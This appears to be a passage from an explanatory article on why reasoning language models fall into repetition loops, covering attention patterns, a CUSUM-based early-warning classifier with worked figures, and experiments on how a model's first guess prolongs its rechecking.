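The researchers also found that shortly before a statement loop, words such as "Wait" and "But" became unusually frequent and received an unusually large share of attention. During the loop, most attention went to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones, a pattern they call V-shaped. Once the recent tokens are all repetitions, attending to them could make another repetition more likely, which would add one more repetition to attend to.

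This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Attention falls on "Wait" more often when the text contains more instances of it, and it must fall on repetitions when the recent text contains nothing else. Knocking out attention to the earlier repetitions could test the idea, but Duan and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

Induction heads may also be involved, since each new copy of a sentence gives them another example to continue. "Repetition neurons" in MLP layers may be involved too, and Duan and colleagues cite work on them by Hiraoka and Inui (2025). But Duan and colleagues didn't switch off the heads or the neurons in their own experiments on reasoning loops, so those experiments don't show how much either contributes to a loop like the one on Problem I-7.

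### Catching a loop early

If the model's vectors change before the wording starts to repeat, a monitor could raise an alarm in time. Duan and colleagues built one for statement loops. A linear classifier gives each sentence a score x, which is higher when the sentence's average vector looks more like looping text. The monitor adds up the scores with a rule called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

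Here r is the average score of normal sentences, so S stays near zero during normal reasoning and grows when high scores continue. The alarm goes off only if S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. For example, suppose r is 0.2, the threshold is 1, and S must be above it for two sentences in a row. The scores 0.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 produce sums of 0, 0.7, 1.5 and 2.4, so the alarm goes off at the fourth sentence. A single sentence with a score of 0.9 would not have set it off.

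Across eight open models, the monitor caught 64% to 76% of loops before they began, an average of 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal solutions. The tests used about equal numbers of looping and normal solutions, but false alarms matter much more when loops are rare. The 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen looped on about 7% of AIME 2025 problems at a temperature of 0.6. If the monitor's rates for this model (74% of loops caught, 24% false alarms) carried over, then out of 1,000 solutions it would catch about 50 of the 67 loops and interrupt 224 normal solutions.

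To break a loop, the researchers inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. When they inserted it after a statement loop had begun, 58% to 82% of solutions ended within about 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. When they inserted it at the early alarm, 66% to 88% did. With 50 loops per model, acting early led to between one and four more finished solutions for each model.

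This intervention shows that inserting new text can often get a model out of a running loop. But the inserted sentence changes everything that follows, so we can't tell from its success whether attention was sustaining the loop. The researchers also measured only whether the model finished, not whether its answer was right. A model that stops halfway through Problem I-7 because it was told to conclude would count as a success even if it guessed.

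### When an early guess conflicts with the reasoning

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model keeps checking an answer it has already found because of a guess it formed as soon as it read the question. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tends to guess 2. Its written reasoning arrives at 3, but it then keeps rechecking the result.

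To measure such guesses, the researchers had models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these answers with the one the model gave after reasoning. In three models, on letter counting, logic and AIME 2024, solutions were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the answers disagreed more. In the groups the researchers compared more closely, the models took about equally long to reach their first answer and the extra length came after it, so the difficulty of the questions may not explain the difference.

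Dang and colleagues went on to test the cause in the distilled Qwen with 14 billion parameters. As soon as the model had written its first answer, they deleted the question from the prompt and let it continue. If L is the length of the original solution, L′ its length with the question deleted, and P the position of the first answer, the share of later reasoning that this saves is

(L − L′)/(L − P)

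For AIME 2024, the saving calculated from the average lengths was (10,796 − 7,706)/(10,796 − 5,023), or about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% on the other tasks. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 37% to 47%, or three more problems out of 30. The researchers attribute such gains largely to solutions that had previously got stuck repeating the same text.

This shows that access to the question prolongs the reasoning. However, deleting the question removes both the early guess and the model's chance to check its answer against the question, which is often a sensible step.

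Another experiment changed the guess. The researchers trained the model on 50 rewordings of a single statement, such as a wrong letter count, and then asked it the corresponding question. On questions where the model's guesses had been close to its final answer, solutions averaged 455 tokens after training on the wrong count and 356 after training on unrelated wrong counts. On questions where its guesses had been far off, solutions averaged 412 tokens after training on the right count and 601 after training on unrelated right counts. This is much better evidence that the guess affects how long the model reflects, although it covers only one model and one simple task.

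The guess may keep its influence through attention. When the model was about to write something like "Wait", its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level. A probe could also decode the guess from the vectors at the question. Both observations are consistent with the effect of deleting the question, but neither shows that the model uses the guess at that moment.

The evidence for a link to endless repetition is weaker. On letter counting, the model got stuck repeating itself in 6.6% of cases where its guesses were far from the last number it wrote, compared with 2.8% of the others. But getting stuck may itself cause the model to write a strange last number, which could explain part of this difference. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's immediate guesses were right on only 3.3% of the problems, and the other two models' guesses were never right. Nearly every contest problem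 therefore creates a conflict with an early guess, but most solutions don't loop, so the conflict alone can't explain which ones do.
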